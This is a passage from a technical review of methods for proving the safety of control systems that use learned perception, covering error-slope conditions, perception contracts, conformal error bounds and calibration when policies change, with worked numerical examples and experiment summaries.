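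Dean and colleagues apply this budget to a vehicle following a series of waypoints. The two parts of the planned deviation are the distance of the waypoints from the training data and the vehicle's lag each time the target moves to the next waypoint. The lag grows with the spacing of the waypoints. A designer can't make both the lag and the gain arbitrarily small, because the dynamics link them. A controller with a low enough gain may therefore follow its route less closely or need waypoints closer together, which slows the vehicle.

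Engineers also have to estimate the slope. Dean and colleagues do this by collecting a second set of images around each training state and taking the steepest growth in error that they observe, Ŝ. Since the steepest growth may occur between samples, they add a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ·(1 + ε/τ) + L·ε/τ

Here every state within the radius has a sample within distance ε, L is the limit on how quickly the error can change between nearby states, and the steepest growth occurs at least τ away from the training state.

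Whether the guarantee is achievable can depend on the margin. Suppose that for the vehicle above Ŝ is 0.5, L is 1 and τ is 1 m. If ε is 0.1 m, the slope could be as high as 0.65, which lowers the largest permitted gain to 1.14, a limit that no controller for this vehicle can meet. If ε is 0.05 m, the slope is at most 0.575 and the largest permitted gain is 1.28, so the controller with a gain of 1.2 qualifies again. But the paper's formula for the number of samples around each training state is r/ε raised to the number of dimensions, so halving ε in a four-dimensional state space raises that number from 160,000 to about 2.6 million.

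L has to be assumed, because collecting more samples doesn't reveal it. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds often contain constants nobody can measure in practice. They also warn against the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, because it typically gives no consistent estimate of a maximum.

### When the condition is necessary

Dean and colleagues asked whether a looser condition would be enough, because robust control has a reputation for excessive caution. They found that for some systems it would not. They consider a controller that should hold a system at a point where perception is exact. R₀ and n are then zero, and the condition reduces to S·G < 1. They prove that if a constant error is the most harmful kind for a system, some perception map with slope S = 1/G will prevent the controller from returning the system to that point.

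The drifting vehicle is such a system. With K = 0.4 its gain is 2, so an error slope of 0.5 makes S·G exactly 1. If the perception map always outputs half the true offset, the controller steers back by 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the offset per step, which only cancels the 20% growth. The vehicle stays where it is, and with a slightly steeper error slope it would move away.

The paper's example is a double integrator, a standard model in which the controller changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. Its perception map estimates both position and velocity, and the error lowers each estimate by S times the true position. If the vehicle is standing still 1 m to the right of its target, the position estimate is too small and the velocity estimate wrongly indicates that the vehicle is moving left. The controller steers left to correct the estimated offset and right to counter the apparent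 motion. At S = 1/G the two responses cancel, so the vehicle doesn't return to the target.

This shows that no looser condition based only on the slope and the gain can work for every perception map. Another map with the same slope may be harmless because its errors point in other directions or occur in other places. An engineer who knows more about the errors, such as a separate bound for each region of the state space, can sometimes prove safety in cases this theorem doesn't cover.

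### Tests in simulation

Dean and colleagues tested their controllers in two simulated settings. In one, a blurry white circle moves across a black 64 × 64 pixel image, and a linear perception map estimates its position. The other uses 800 × 600 pixel dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA.

The CARLA experiments used two perception maps. One was a convolutional neural network trained on about 30,000 images. The other was a simplified version of the ORB-SLAM program. This version estimated the camera's position by matching features of the current image to those in about 200 reference images with known positions. In all three cases, the error grew with the distance to the nearest training point roughly as the slope assumption requires.

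The team compared controllers designed with the gain condition to two standard designs. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimizes the average cost under random noise, while L1 control minimizes the worst deviation under bounded noise. Both treat the perception error as noise whose size doesn't depend on the state. Over 200 runs, the standard controllers drove the system away from the training data until perception and control failed, while the controllers with the gain condition kept it in a bounded neighborhood of the data.

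The theorem does not cover the ORB-SLAM result, because failed feature matching can make the position estimate jump, which violates the smoothness assumption. The robust controllers still behaved safely with ORB-SLAM. The tests were undemanding in other ways. The simulated car followed a single fixed route and moved as a double integrator in each direction, so the controller's linear model of the dynamics was correct.

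### A drone with too steep a slope

In *Robust, Perception Based Control with Quadrotors* (2020), Jarin-Lipschitz, Li and colleagues applied the method to a 256-gram drone that estimates its position and velocity from a camera and motion sensors. They recorded circular flights, compared the estimates with those of an accurate motion-capture system, and calculated the slope of the error, which was 11.7 in simulation and 14.4 on the real drone.

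No controller can satisfy the theorem with such a slope. A slope of 1 already allows a perception map that outputs the same position wherever the drone is, and a drone does not return to its path on its own. So the team's optimization found no solution.

They attributed the steep slopes to a few bad measurements, especially of velocity, and designed their controllers with a smaller slope that made the problem solvable. This was a reasonable engineering choice, but the theorem no longer covers the result, because it requires a slope that holds for the outliers too.

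The robust design still tracked the circle considerably better than an L1 controller without the gain condition, and about as well as a carefully tuned conventional controller in good conditions. The conventional controller got worse in weaker light and with fewer visible features, while the robust one continued to track well. But on the real drone, the only robust controller stable enough to test was one optimized to imitate an existing controller. It controlled only horizontal motion, and the conventional controller handled height for safety.

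### Limits that better design cannot remove

A perception map can be exact almost everywhere and still destabilize a control loop. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) construct an unstable system whose map is correct throughout an interval except at a single point, where it outputs zero. The map's average error over the interval is therefore zero. A particular sequence of waypoints takes the system to that point, where the wrong estimate causes the controller to leave out a correction, and the system reaches the edge of the interval. From there on the map always outputs zero, so the controller stops correcting and the system diverges.

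A guarantee therefore needs a limit on the error at every point, and establishing one takes a lot of data. Dean and Recht analyze a controller that treats its estimates as exact. The estimates come from a perception map that averages the labels of similar training images. Their bound on the performance lost to perception error shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training samples and p is the number of state dimensions that affect the image. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data when p is 2 and 1,024 times as much when p is 6.

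How much a control loop benefits from a better learned component depends on the loop's dynamics. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, bounds how far a system's final state moves when one of the N samples used to train its learned component is replaced. The bound is the change in the learned function, which falls as 1/N in several common cases, multiplied by a gain that depends on the dynamics. Two loops can therefore generalize differently even if their learned components are equally stable under changes to the training data.

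Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, show how the view of the sensor can raise the lowest achievable gain. They simulated a cart that balances a 1 m pole while a camera sees only the lower part of the pole. The controller knows the position of the highest visible point. For a linear model of the system, the gain from measurement error to that point's position is at least

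(p·q − 1) / (q − p)

where p is the factor by which the pole's tilt grows per time step if the controller does nothing, and q depends on the height of the visible point. The lower the point, the closer q gets to p and the higher this floor rises. With the masses and time step of the simulation, the floor is about 2.1 when 90 cm of the pole is visible, 2.9 at 80 cm and 3.9 at 70 cm. If perception error grows with that point's distance from the training data, S·G can stay below 1 at 70 cm only if the slope is less than about 0.26.

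Xu and colleagues then trained controllers on images, some by reinforcement learning and some by fitting a model of the dynamics and designing a robust controller for it. With both approaches, hiding more of the pole made the controllers perform worse and need more training data. The perception networks estimated the visible point about equally well however much of the pole was hidden, but the loop amplified their errors more when more of it was hidden. Hiding the pole degraded performance most in controllers that used color images, which gave larger errors than depth images.

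For an engineer, this means that moving a camera or adding a sensor can sometimes achieve what further training of the perception map can't.

### Nonlinear systems

Most robots have nonlinear dynamics, so a single gain doesn't describe the whole system. Several methods keep the structure of the argument but calculate the gain along a planned path. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) uses contraction theory, which studies when neighboring trajectories converge. If a controller shrinks the distance to the planned path at rate λ, and errors and disturbances push the system away at a speed of at most w, the distance settles at no more than w/λ. Here 1/λ serves as the gain.

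The result is a tube around the path, and the tube contains every state the system can reach. Chou and colleagues estimate a limit on the perception error that holds with high probability in a trusted domain near the data. Their planner accepts only paths whose tubes stay inside that domain and clear of obstacles. In simulations with a car, a drone and a robot arm, their method reached its goals safely, while planners that ignored the trusted domain or the estimation error could be unsafe. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2021) also treat nonlinear systems in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, using controllers designed to remain safe despite error in the learned measurement model.

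*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct extension of system level synthesis. It replaces the fixed slope with a limit on perception error that varies over the state space. A pretrained vision network and a small learned projection reduce each image to a few numbers. The limit is a polynomial b(x), fitted to lie above nearly all the errors in the calibration data.

The planner then chooses the path, the controller and the width of the tube together. For each time step, it adds up the worst-case effects of disturbances, perception errors and the error from approximating the dynamics as linear, assuming the system stays in the tube. The total must not exceed the tube's width. The linear theorem combines two bounds in the same way, but here the check is repeated along the path.

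Choosing the path and controller together also lets the planner avoid places where perception is poor. In a simulated parking lot with an overhead camera, an almost opaque obstruction hides the middle of the lot. The planner takes the car around the hidden area, while a planner that assumes perfect perception sends it through that area.

Leeman and colleagues compared their method with that planner and with one that seeks out good measurements but leaves no safety margin. They ran 750 trials per task, from 15 starting states. The table gives the share of trials in which the system violated a constraint, for instance by hitting an obstacle.

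| Task | Leeman and colleagues | Planner that assumes perfect perception | Planner without a safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving between areas of good and bad sensing | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car with overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Drone with onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The planner that assumes perfect perception did just as well on the last two tasks, though its tubes were wider for the drone. For the humanoid, both methods found the same solution because the limit on measurement error was the same everywhere, so no states offered better perception than others.

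The proof assumes that b(x) is never too low, but the fitted polynomial sometimes was, so the 1.6% for the car doesn't contradict the proof. On 500 random states, the polynomial covered 91% of the errors when fitted to 50 calibration points and 99% when fitted to 500 or more.

The team also drove a small wheeled robot through an office using its onboard camera. The robot stayed inside the calculated tubes in all three runs, but three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. Leeman and colleagues say b(x) is most reliable near its calibration data. In a new environment, engineers would have to refit b(x), though they could keep the perception map.

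## Bounding perception error state by state for a fixed controller

The slope-and-gain condition of the previous section helps engineers design a controller around the errors of a perception map. Often the controller already exists, and they need to know whether it is safe with their perception map. A complete proof would have to cover every image the camera could take. But no formula gives the image for each state, because the image also depends on the light, the road surface and the weather.

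Engineers can leave the images out of the proof and bound only the resulting perception errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats the perception map's output as the true value plus an unknown error v. The engineers already know the controller and the dynamics, so the proof only needs a bound on v.

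### From an error limit to the reachable states

Reachability analysis computes a set for each time step that contains every state the system could be in. It begins with all possible starting states. For each state, it considers every estimate within the error limit, the action the controller would take on that estimate, and the state that would follow. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for all of those time steps.

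The drifting vehicle from the previous section makes a simple case. If its true offset is x and it steers back by 0.7 times the estimate x + v, then

next offset = 1.2x − 0.7(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.7v

Suppose the vehicle starts within 0.4 m of its line and the perception error never exceeds 0.3 m. After one step the offset is at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41 m, after two steps it is at most 0.415 m, and it never exceeds 0.42 m. With an error limit of 1 m, the same calculation gives bounds of 0.9 m and then 1.15 m, approaching 1.4 m. If the lane ends at 1 m, the second calculation can't show that the vehicle stays in its lane, even if the real errors are small. A loose error limit widens the set of possible offsets at every step, and each set is the starting point for the next.

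For nonlinear systems, verification software can rarely compute the exact sets, so it uses simpler shapes that contain them. Geng and colleagues use Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial and an interval large enough to cover the polynomial's error. The extra space in these shapes also accumulates.

### Perception contracts

A single error limit for all states is wasteful, because the same error can be harmless in one state and dangerous in another. A perception contract M therefore gives each state x its own set M(x) of permitted outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two requirements:

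1. Conformance: in every state and environment under consideration, the perception map's output lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: the loop stays safe whichever output from M(x) the controller receives.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A contract that permits every output always conforms, and one that permits only the exact value is correct for any controller that works with perfect perception. A contract that meets both requirements proves the loop safe, provided the states considered include every state the loop can reach. This condition does not make the argument circular, because a crude outer bound on the reachable states is enough to start with, and the contract can then be used to prove a much tighter one.

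Suppose the drifting vehicle must stay within 1 m of its line. If the perception map outputs z, the next offset is 1.2x − 0.7z, which lies between −1 and 1 whenever z is between (1.2x − 1)/0.7 and (1.2x + 1)/0.7.

| True offset | Outputs that keep the vehicle in its lane |
|---|---|
| 0 m | −1.43 to 1.43 m |
| 0.5 m | −0.57 to 2.29 m |
| 1 m | 0.29 to 3.14 m |

At the right edge, the map can safely overestimate the offset by more than 2 m but underestimate it by at most 0.71 m. A single limit for all states and both directions would have to be 0.71 m, even though errors twice that size do no harm on the center line.

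In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) build contracts from such a safety condition. They divide the state space into cells and fit a linear function in each cell that predicts the map's typical output from the true value. They then center a ball on this prediction and make it as large as possible without including any output that violates the safety condition.

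If the map in the example typically reports 80% of the true offset, the ball for a cell from 0 to 1 m has a radius of 0.51 m, because the radius that is safe at the cell's outer edge applies to the whole cell. Splitting the cell in half raises the radius of the inner half to 0.97 m. The contract then covers more of the map's real outputs without changing the map.

Hsieh and colleagues tested this on a simulated electric vehicle that keeps its lane with LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings in camera images. The controller steers by the heading error plus a term that grows with the distance from the lane's center. The cells covered offsets of up to 1.2 m and heading errors of up to 15°. For each cell, the team collected at least 300 images from three types of road, during the day and at dawn.

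They required that a combined measure of heading and distance error never grow from one step to the next. A program verifier confirmed that the controller's code met this condition for every output the contract allowed. They then measured what fraction of LaneNet's outputs the contract covered. With the smallest cells, coverage exceeded 90% in several cells but was close to zero in a band of cells where the combined error was already near zero.

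Coverage is low in those cells because a vehicle with no tracking error can't reduce it further, so even a tiny perception error breaks the rule that the tracking error must not grow. This doesn't mean that LaneNet is dangerous there. When the team measured tracking error by distance alone, the low-coverage region moved to the center line, and with a third measure it shrank to a small area around perfect alignment. A less demanding requirement near the center could therefore eliminate it.

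The proof covers the loop with the contract in place of LaneNet. Hsieh and colleagues measured how well LaneNet matches the contract only on sampled images. They also warn against reading the coverage as a probability of safety, because they sampled states evenly, while a real vehicle visits some states more often than others.

### Refining a contract when the proof fails

Li and colleagues start from the perception map's actual outputs and check safety afterward. Their algorithm works as follows:

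1. It runs the perception map on sampled states and environments, and fits the center and radius of M(x) so that the contract covers a chosen share of the outputs.
2. It computes the states the loop can reach under this contract.
3. If they all lie in the required region, the proof is complete. If at some time they all lie outside it, the algorithm returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
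4. If only some of them lie outside, it splits the starting states into smaller sets, drops environments where the estimates are far off, and fits a new contract.

Their main case is an aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 km away. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The team varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. They wanted a contract with at least 90% conformance. To estimate conformance to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, they needed about 34,500 samples and used 40,000.

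After 12 refinements, the algorithm found a set of environments in which the aircraft stays in the required region under the contract. It had removed most environments with very weak or very strong ambient light, along with a pocket of nearly normal ambient light where sun glare made the runway too bright for the network. Some dim environments remained because the sun made up for the weak ambient light. An engineer would have had trouble guessing this pattern in advance.

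All 30 simulated landings in the remaining environments met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the removed environments violated it. The algorithm returned a counterexample for a second set of starting positions, and all 30 simulations from that counterexample failed.

The final contract covered 92.4% of the sampled outputs, and 98.6% of those along the 30 landings. About 14 outputs per landing still fell outside the contract, and one landing left the computed reachable set. The proof assumes that every output conforms, so the safe landings are evidence from simulation and don't follow from the theorem.

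The gap was wider in a second case, a drone flying through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator. Its contract covered only 72.4% of the sampled outputs. The drone still met the requirement in all 20 simulations in environments the algorithm kept, but violated it in 19 of 20 simulations in other environments.

### An error limit for a whole run

To get a guarantee for a whole landing, engineers need a limit that holds for all its images at once with a known probability. Conformal prediction can provide one. In its basic form, it takes N calibration errors and a permitted failure probability α, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position

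⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration errors and 90% confidence, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the limit is the 90th smallest error. If the new error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. The shape of the error distribution doesn't matter.

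The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Whole runs meet this condition if they use the same controller and start from states drawn in the same way, but successive images from one run don't, because each depends on the ones before it.

One way to bound the error over a whole run is to calibrate each time step separately and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 90 steps and 95% confidence, each step gets 0.05/90, and a finite bound requires at least 1,799 calibration runs. Another way is to calibrate on only the largest error in each run, which requires only 19 runs, but then the hardest place on the route determines the bound for all the others.

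Geng and colleagues calibrate the limit on perception error by region of the state space instead of by time step, because perception errors often depend more on the state than on the time. Camera images blur at high speed, and a laser scanner gets misleading reflections at certain angles. Suppose a car needs 5 steps to pass a difficult corner and can arrive there anywhere from step 20 to step 35. A limit based on time must be high for about 20 steps, while one based on state is high only in the corner.

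The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into M regions, and give region i a failure probability αᵢ, so that these add up to α.
2. For each calibration run, record its largest error within each region.
3. Apply the quantile rule to each region's list, with αᵢ in place of α.
4. Use the resulting limit in the reachability analysis whenever the state is in that region.

The chance that an error exceeds the limit in at least one region is at most the sum of the αᵢ, which is α. The reachable sets therefore contain the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

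Dividing α unevenly among the regions can tighten the bound where errors vary widely. With 1,500 runs, five regions and α = 5%, an even split gives each region 1% and uses the 1,486th smallest value in each list. If one region has widely scattered errors, engineers can give it 3% and use the 1,456th value, which may be much lower. The other four then get 0.5% each and use the 1,494th value, which is only slightly higher if their errors are all small.

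Geng and colleagues choose the boundaries and the shares with a genetic algorithm. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half of 1,000 candidate solutions, then recombines and randomly alters those. It favors low limits in regions that the system visits often and early in a run, since early errors have the most time to accumulate. The team chooses the regions using one set of runs and calibrates the limits using another, so that the choice doesn't bias the calibration.

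### Merging branches

Regions make reachability analysis slower. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the software must track the part on each side separately, with a different error limit. These parts can split again at later steps, and their number can grow exponentially.

Geng and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of branches. When the analysis exceeds it, the algorithm groups branches whose midpoints are close together and replaces each group with one set that contains all its members. Merging the intervals from 0.8 to 1.0 and from 0.9 to 1.2 adds nothing, because together they already cover 0.8 to 1.2. Merging distant intervals would add the gap between them, which makes the outer limit looser but still valid.

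### Mountain Car and a racing car

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth to get up a hill. One neural network estimates the car's position from images, and another controls its thrust. Blur added to the images made the errors much larger in some positions than in others. The experiment used 4,000 runs of 90 steps, half of them for testing, with a target confidence of 95%.

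An existing method, used for comparison, sets an error limit for each time step by weighting the steps. With seven regions, the state-based method gave reachable sets with a total width of 4.36, 21% less than the best time-based result of 5.51. Its error limits held throughout 95.2% of test runs, against 94.2% for the time-based method, and both figures are consistent with the target given a sampling error of about half a percentage point. But with only two regions, the total width was at least 9.5, much worse than the time-based method. Verification with seven regions also took 256 hours instead of 48.

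In the second test, a one-tenth-scale racing car turned a corner using a laser scanner and a controller that always steers fully left or fully right. The best division had nine regions and gave reachable sets with a total area of 2.456 m², 0.5% less than the 2.469 m² of the best time-based result. The guaranteed distance from the wall was 21.0 cm, compared with at most 20.0 cm for the time-based results. The gain was probably small because all runs began in the same small area with the same throttle, so time already predicted the car's position well.

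Most branches in this test came from the controller's abrupt switches between left and right. The team varied the maximum number of branches to measure how much merging them worsens the results.

| Maximum branches | Total area of reachable sets | Guaranteed distance from wall | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.89 m² | 9.0 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.06 m² | 19.9 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.61 m² | 21.0 cm | 109 hours |
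| 300 | 2.46 m² | 21.0 cm | 213 hours |
| 500 | 2.45 m² | 21.0 cm | 336 hours |

Above 100 branches, extra computing time no longer improved the distance from the wall. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the number of branches grows very large. An engineer who only needs to rule out a collision could therefore stop at 100.

### Checking a guarantee in a new environment

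A guarantee from one environment may not hold in another, even with the same controller. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate whether a guarantee still holds in a new environment. The method divides states and estimates into bins, counts how often each estimate occurs in each state, and puts a confidence interval around each frequency. A program then finds the lowest probability of success compatible with all the intervals.

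They collect more data in the new environment and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new frequencies lie inside the old intervals. This gives a nested guarantee of the form "with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β." Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new frequencies but lower the guaranteed success rate.

The team tested this on a simulated agent that must reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. In four data sets from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with strongly biased estimates, it was 0.0000, and the agent's success rate had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. These cases were easy to tell apart. The team left out environments with milder bias, where a user would most need help, because they could not establish whether the old guarantee still applied there.

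The theorem also requires the lowest confidence among all the states, whereas the experiments report the median. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a few states with little data can make the minimum uselessly low. But the median can be high even when confidence is low in almost half the states, and those could include the dangerous ones.

### Generated images in place of the camera

Another approach keeps the images in the proof and replaces the camera with a world model, a network that learns to generate what a sensor would observe in each state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a world model whose inputs are the state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. An engineer can set a range for each condition, and the verification then covers every image the model can generate within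 those ranges. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose random inputs have no clear physical meaning.

The benchmark is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances (up to 60 m) and speeds (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells and searched each cell for a run that ends in a collision. Where they found none, they computed the set of states reachable from the start. If that set was too loose, they computed reachable states backward from the collision.

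| Image generator | Safe cells | Cells with a failure | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, color | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method left 3,868 cells undecided with the same GAN. With the world model, the team had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They also used a simpler perception network for the color images than the original benchmark did, because attention layers are much harder to verify.

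Most of the cells with a failure reflect the limits of the brakes rather than perception errors. At the benchmark's full braking of 7.93 m/s², a car going 30 m/s needs 57 m to stop. By the same calculation, nearly a third of the starting conditions lead to a collision that no controller could prevent.

The guarantees apply to the generated images and carry over to a real camera only as far as its images match the generated ones. On held-out color images, the world model scored 0.823 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, while the benchmark's GAN scored 0.489. But the held-out images also came from a driving simulator, and no theorem bounds the difference between the world model's images and a real camera's.

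### Correcting perception while the system runs

Contracts can also help during operation. A contract gives the possible outputs for a known state, but a running system has only the output, so engineers need the inverse, the set of states that could have produced that output. For example, suppose a contract permits outputs within 0.2 m of 80% of the true offset. If the output is 0.4 m, the true offset is between 0.25 m and 0.75 m, and a cautious controller can steer as if it were 0.75 m.

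Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a neural network to produce such sets for a drone landing on a pad it located by camera. Training penalized sets that missed the pad's true position. It also penalized large sets, because a set that covers the whole room is never wrong but gives the controller no information. On test data, fewer than 0.2% of the sets missed the true position. In flight experiments, the drone landed safely with a controller that used these sets, while a baseline controller without them failed.

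*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the same idea to simulated cruise control in different weather. The system infers a set of possible states from the perception output and acts on the riskiest one. It prevented a safety violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system caused one, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to inferred sets that did not contain the true state.

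### The environments and the controller behind a bound

A contract covers only the conditions in which engineers sampled the perception map. The landing contract covers ranges of ambient light and sun angle, but a dirty lens could cause errors that are not in its data. The drone's contract might also fit poorly on a different path. Li and colleagues sampled the drone's perception along its planned path because its estimates depend on earlier images and get worse in sharp turns.

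Limits estimated from whole runs also depend on the controller that produced the runs, even if the perception map and the regions stay the same. Suppose each image in some region has a 1% chance of causing a large error, independently of the others. If the controller takes 5 images while crossing the region, only 4.9% of runs contain a large error, so a 95% limit can be smaller than that error. If a new controller drives more slowly and takes 50 images, 39.5% of runs contain a large error, and the same limit holds in only about 60% of runs. Engineers who change the controller therefore have to collect new runs and calibrate again, unless the calibration holds for any planner.

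## Keeping an error bound valid when the policy changes

Recalibrating after every change of controller doesn't fully solve this problem, because the new calibration usually changes the controller again. Suppose a robot's planner keeps a distance from obstacles equal to the calibrated error bound. New runs give a new bound, which changes the planner's routes, so the robot sees the obstacles from different places. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) points out that this happens even with the first calibration. Engineers calibrate a perception system on runs in which the planner used the system's raw output. They then give the planner the calibrated output, and the robot takes different routes from those in the calibration data.

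### A safety margin that causes the accident

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The error is in a learned model of the system's motion and not in a perception map, but the circle is the same. A position x must stay above zero. The control input u and the position determine the true speed, while the learned model has the direction of the control reversed:

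true speed = −(1 + x) · u

speed according to the model = u

The calibration runs use a constant input of −0.3, start between 0 and 1, and last 2 seconds. This input moves the system away from zero, so every run is safe. In 90% of the runs, the model's speed error never exceeds 1.34.

An engineer now builds a controller that uses 1.34 as a safety margin. It chooses u so that, according to the model, even an error of that size could not carry the system below zero. With the paper's settings, this gives u = 1.34 − 0.5x. This input drives the system toward zero at a speed of at least 1.34, although the model predicts motion away from zero, and every run becomes unsafe within 0.75 seconds. The model's error is now above 2.5 at the start of every run, so the 1.34 limit, which held in 90% of the calibration runs, fails in every new run.

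The example is artificial, since few learned models get the direction of a control wrong. But the engineer could not have detected the problem from the calibration data.

### Choosing a policy by its estimated risk

Engineers introduce a further bias when they use calibration data to choose among policies. Suppose they want a policy that violates a constraint at most 5% of the time, so they test each candidate on 100 cases and pass those with five violations or fewer. A policy with a true violation rate of 10% has a 5.8% chance of passing. If they test 20 such policies independently, the chance that at least one passes is 69%.

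A natural procedure is to deploy the most strongly optimized policy that still looks safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this favors policies whose risk the data understate, which makes it another case of selection on error, with the risk estimate as the evaluator.

Both problems occur together when a policy learns from its own results. Past observations determine the next policy, which determines the next observations. Statisticians call this a feedback covariate shift. Clara Fannjiang and coauthors formalized it in 2022 for the design of biomolecules, where researchers measure some molecules, fit a model to the results, and use it to decide which molecules to make next. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from an ordinary shift, in which the new policy doesn't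 depend on the data. Standard corrections reweight each old observation by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy. They can fail under feedback because they treat the new policy as independent of the data.

### Calibrating on every position in a room

Dixit and colleagues remove the dependence on the planner by calibrating on all the places where the robot could be. Their robot walks on four legs and has to cross a room of 8 by 8 m without touching the chairs in it. A pretrained network draws boxes around the chairs, and the calibration determines how much to enlarge the boxes:

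1. The team simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each.
2. In each room, they ran the network from 2,000 sampled robot positions. They recorded the smallest enlargement with which the boxes covered every visible chair from every position.
3. They applied the conformal quantile rule to the resulting 400 numbers, one per room.

The enlargement then has the chosen probability of being large enough in a new room. The planner decides which positions the robot visits, but the bound covers all the sampled positions, so engineers can change the planner without recalibrating. They can also try several planners and keep the best, because the choice doesn't affect the bound.

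With an allowed failure rate of 15%, the boxes had to grow by 0.75 m on every side, compared with 0.05 m when the team calibrated on the average over positions. The extra 0.75 m could easily block a room, so the robot combines its views as it walks and treats a spot as occupied only if it lay inside the boxes in every view so far. This is sound because the limit holds for all positions at once. If every set of boxes contains the chairs, so does the overlap of the sets. With an average-case limit, a single bad view can erase part of a chair from the map.

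Fine-tuning the network on similar rooms can make the boxes more accurate, but it leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for each, the enlargement fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of the tests. With 300 rooms for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in only 76%.

To test how changing the planner affects each kind of calibration, the team made the planner put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal. A misdetection means the robot's map showed part of a chair as free space at some point in the trial.

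| Calibration | Planner | Misdetections | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | Original | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | More goal-directed | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | Original | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | More goal-directed | 2% | 0% |

The average-case method missed the 15% target by a wide margin with both planners, and the worst-case method met it with both. The planner's effect is less certain, because with about 100 rooms per row, a rise from 54% to 64% could be chance.

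The fall in collisions from 14% to 2% is harder to explain by chance, and it goes in the opposite direction. A misdetection causes a collision only if the robot walks into the part of the chair that is missing from its map. With the more goal-directed planner, the maps were wrong at least as often, but the robot rarely walked into the missing parts. A misdetection rate therefore can't be used in place of a collision rate, even when only the planner changes.

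In a test with real chairs over 30 room layouts, the robot with worst-case calibration avoided collisions in 90% of the trials, above the guaranteed 85%. With average-case calibration, it misdetected free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. These rooms had four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the result.

The guarantee also requires that the chairs stay still and that the planner avoid any state from which a collision is unavoidable. The planner must use positions that the calibration covered, so Dixit and colleagues give it the same 2,000 points.

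### Capping the change from a safe policy

Nobody can check every answer a language model might give, as one can check every position in a small room. Prinster and colleagues instead limit how far a new policy can move from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable. Let π₀ be the safe policy and π the new one, and suppose the new policy may make no action more than five times as likely as before:

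π(a) ≤ 5 · π₀(a) for every action a

Adding this up over all the actions that violate the constraint gives

violation rate of π ≤ 5 · violation rate of π₀

Suppose the new policy makes no action more than five times as likely as the safe policy does. If the safe policy violates the constraint 1% of the time, the new one does so at most 5% of the time. This holds whichever actions are violations and however developers trained the new policy. A limit on KL divergence is weaker in this respect because it restricts an average over actions, so single actions can still become far more than five times as likely.

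To impose a cap β on an already optimized policy, the method lowers any action probability above β · π₀(a) to that value. The probabilities then sum to less than one, so the method has to scale them up, which loosens the cap. If a cap of 5 removes 20% of the total probability, the scaling divides by 0.8 and the final ratio can reach 6.25. The 5% guarantee therefore holds only if the *final* ratio is at most 5.

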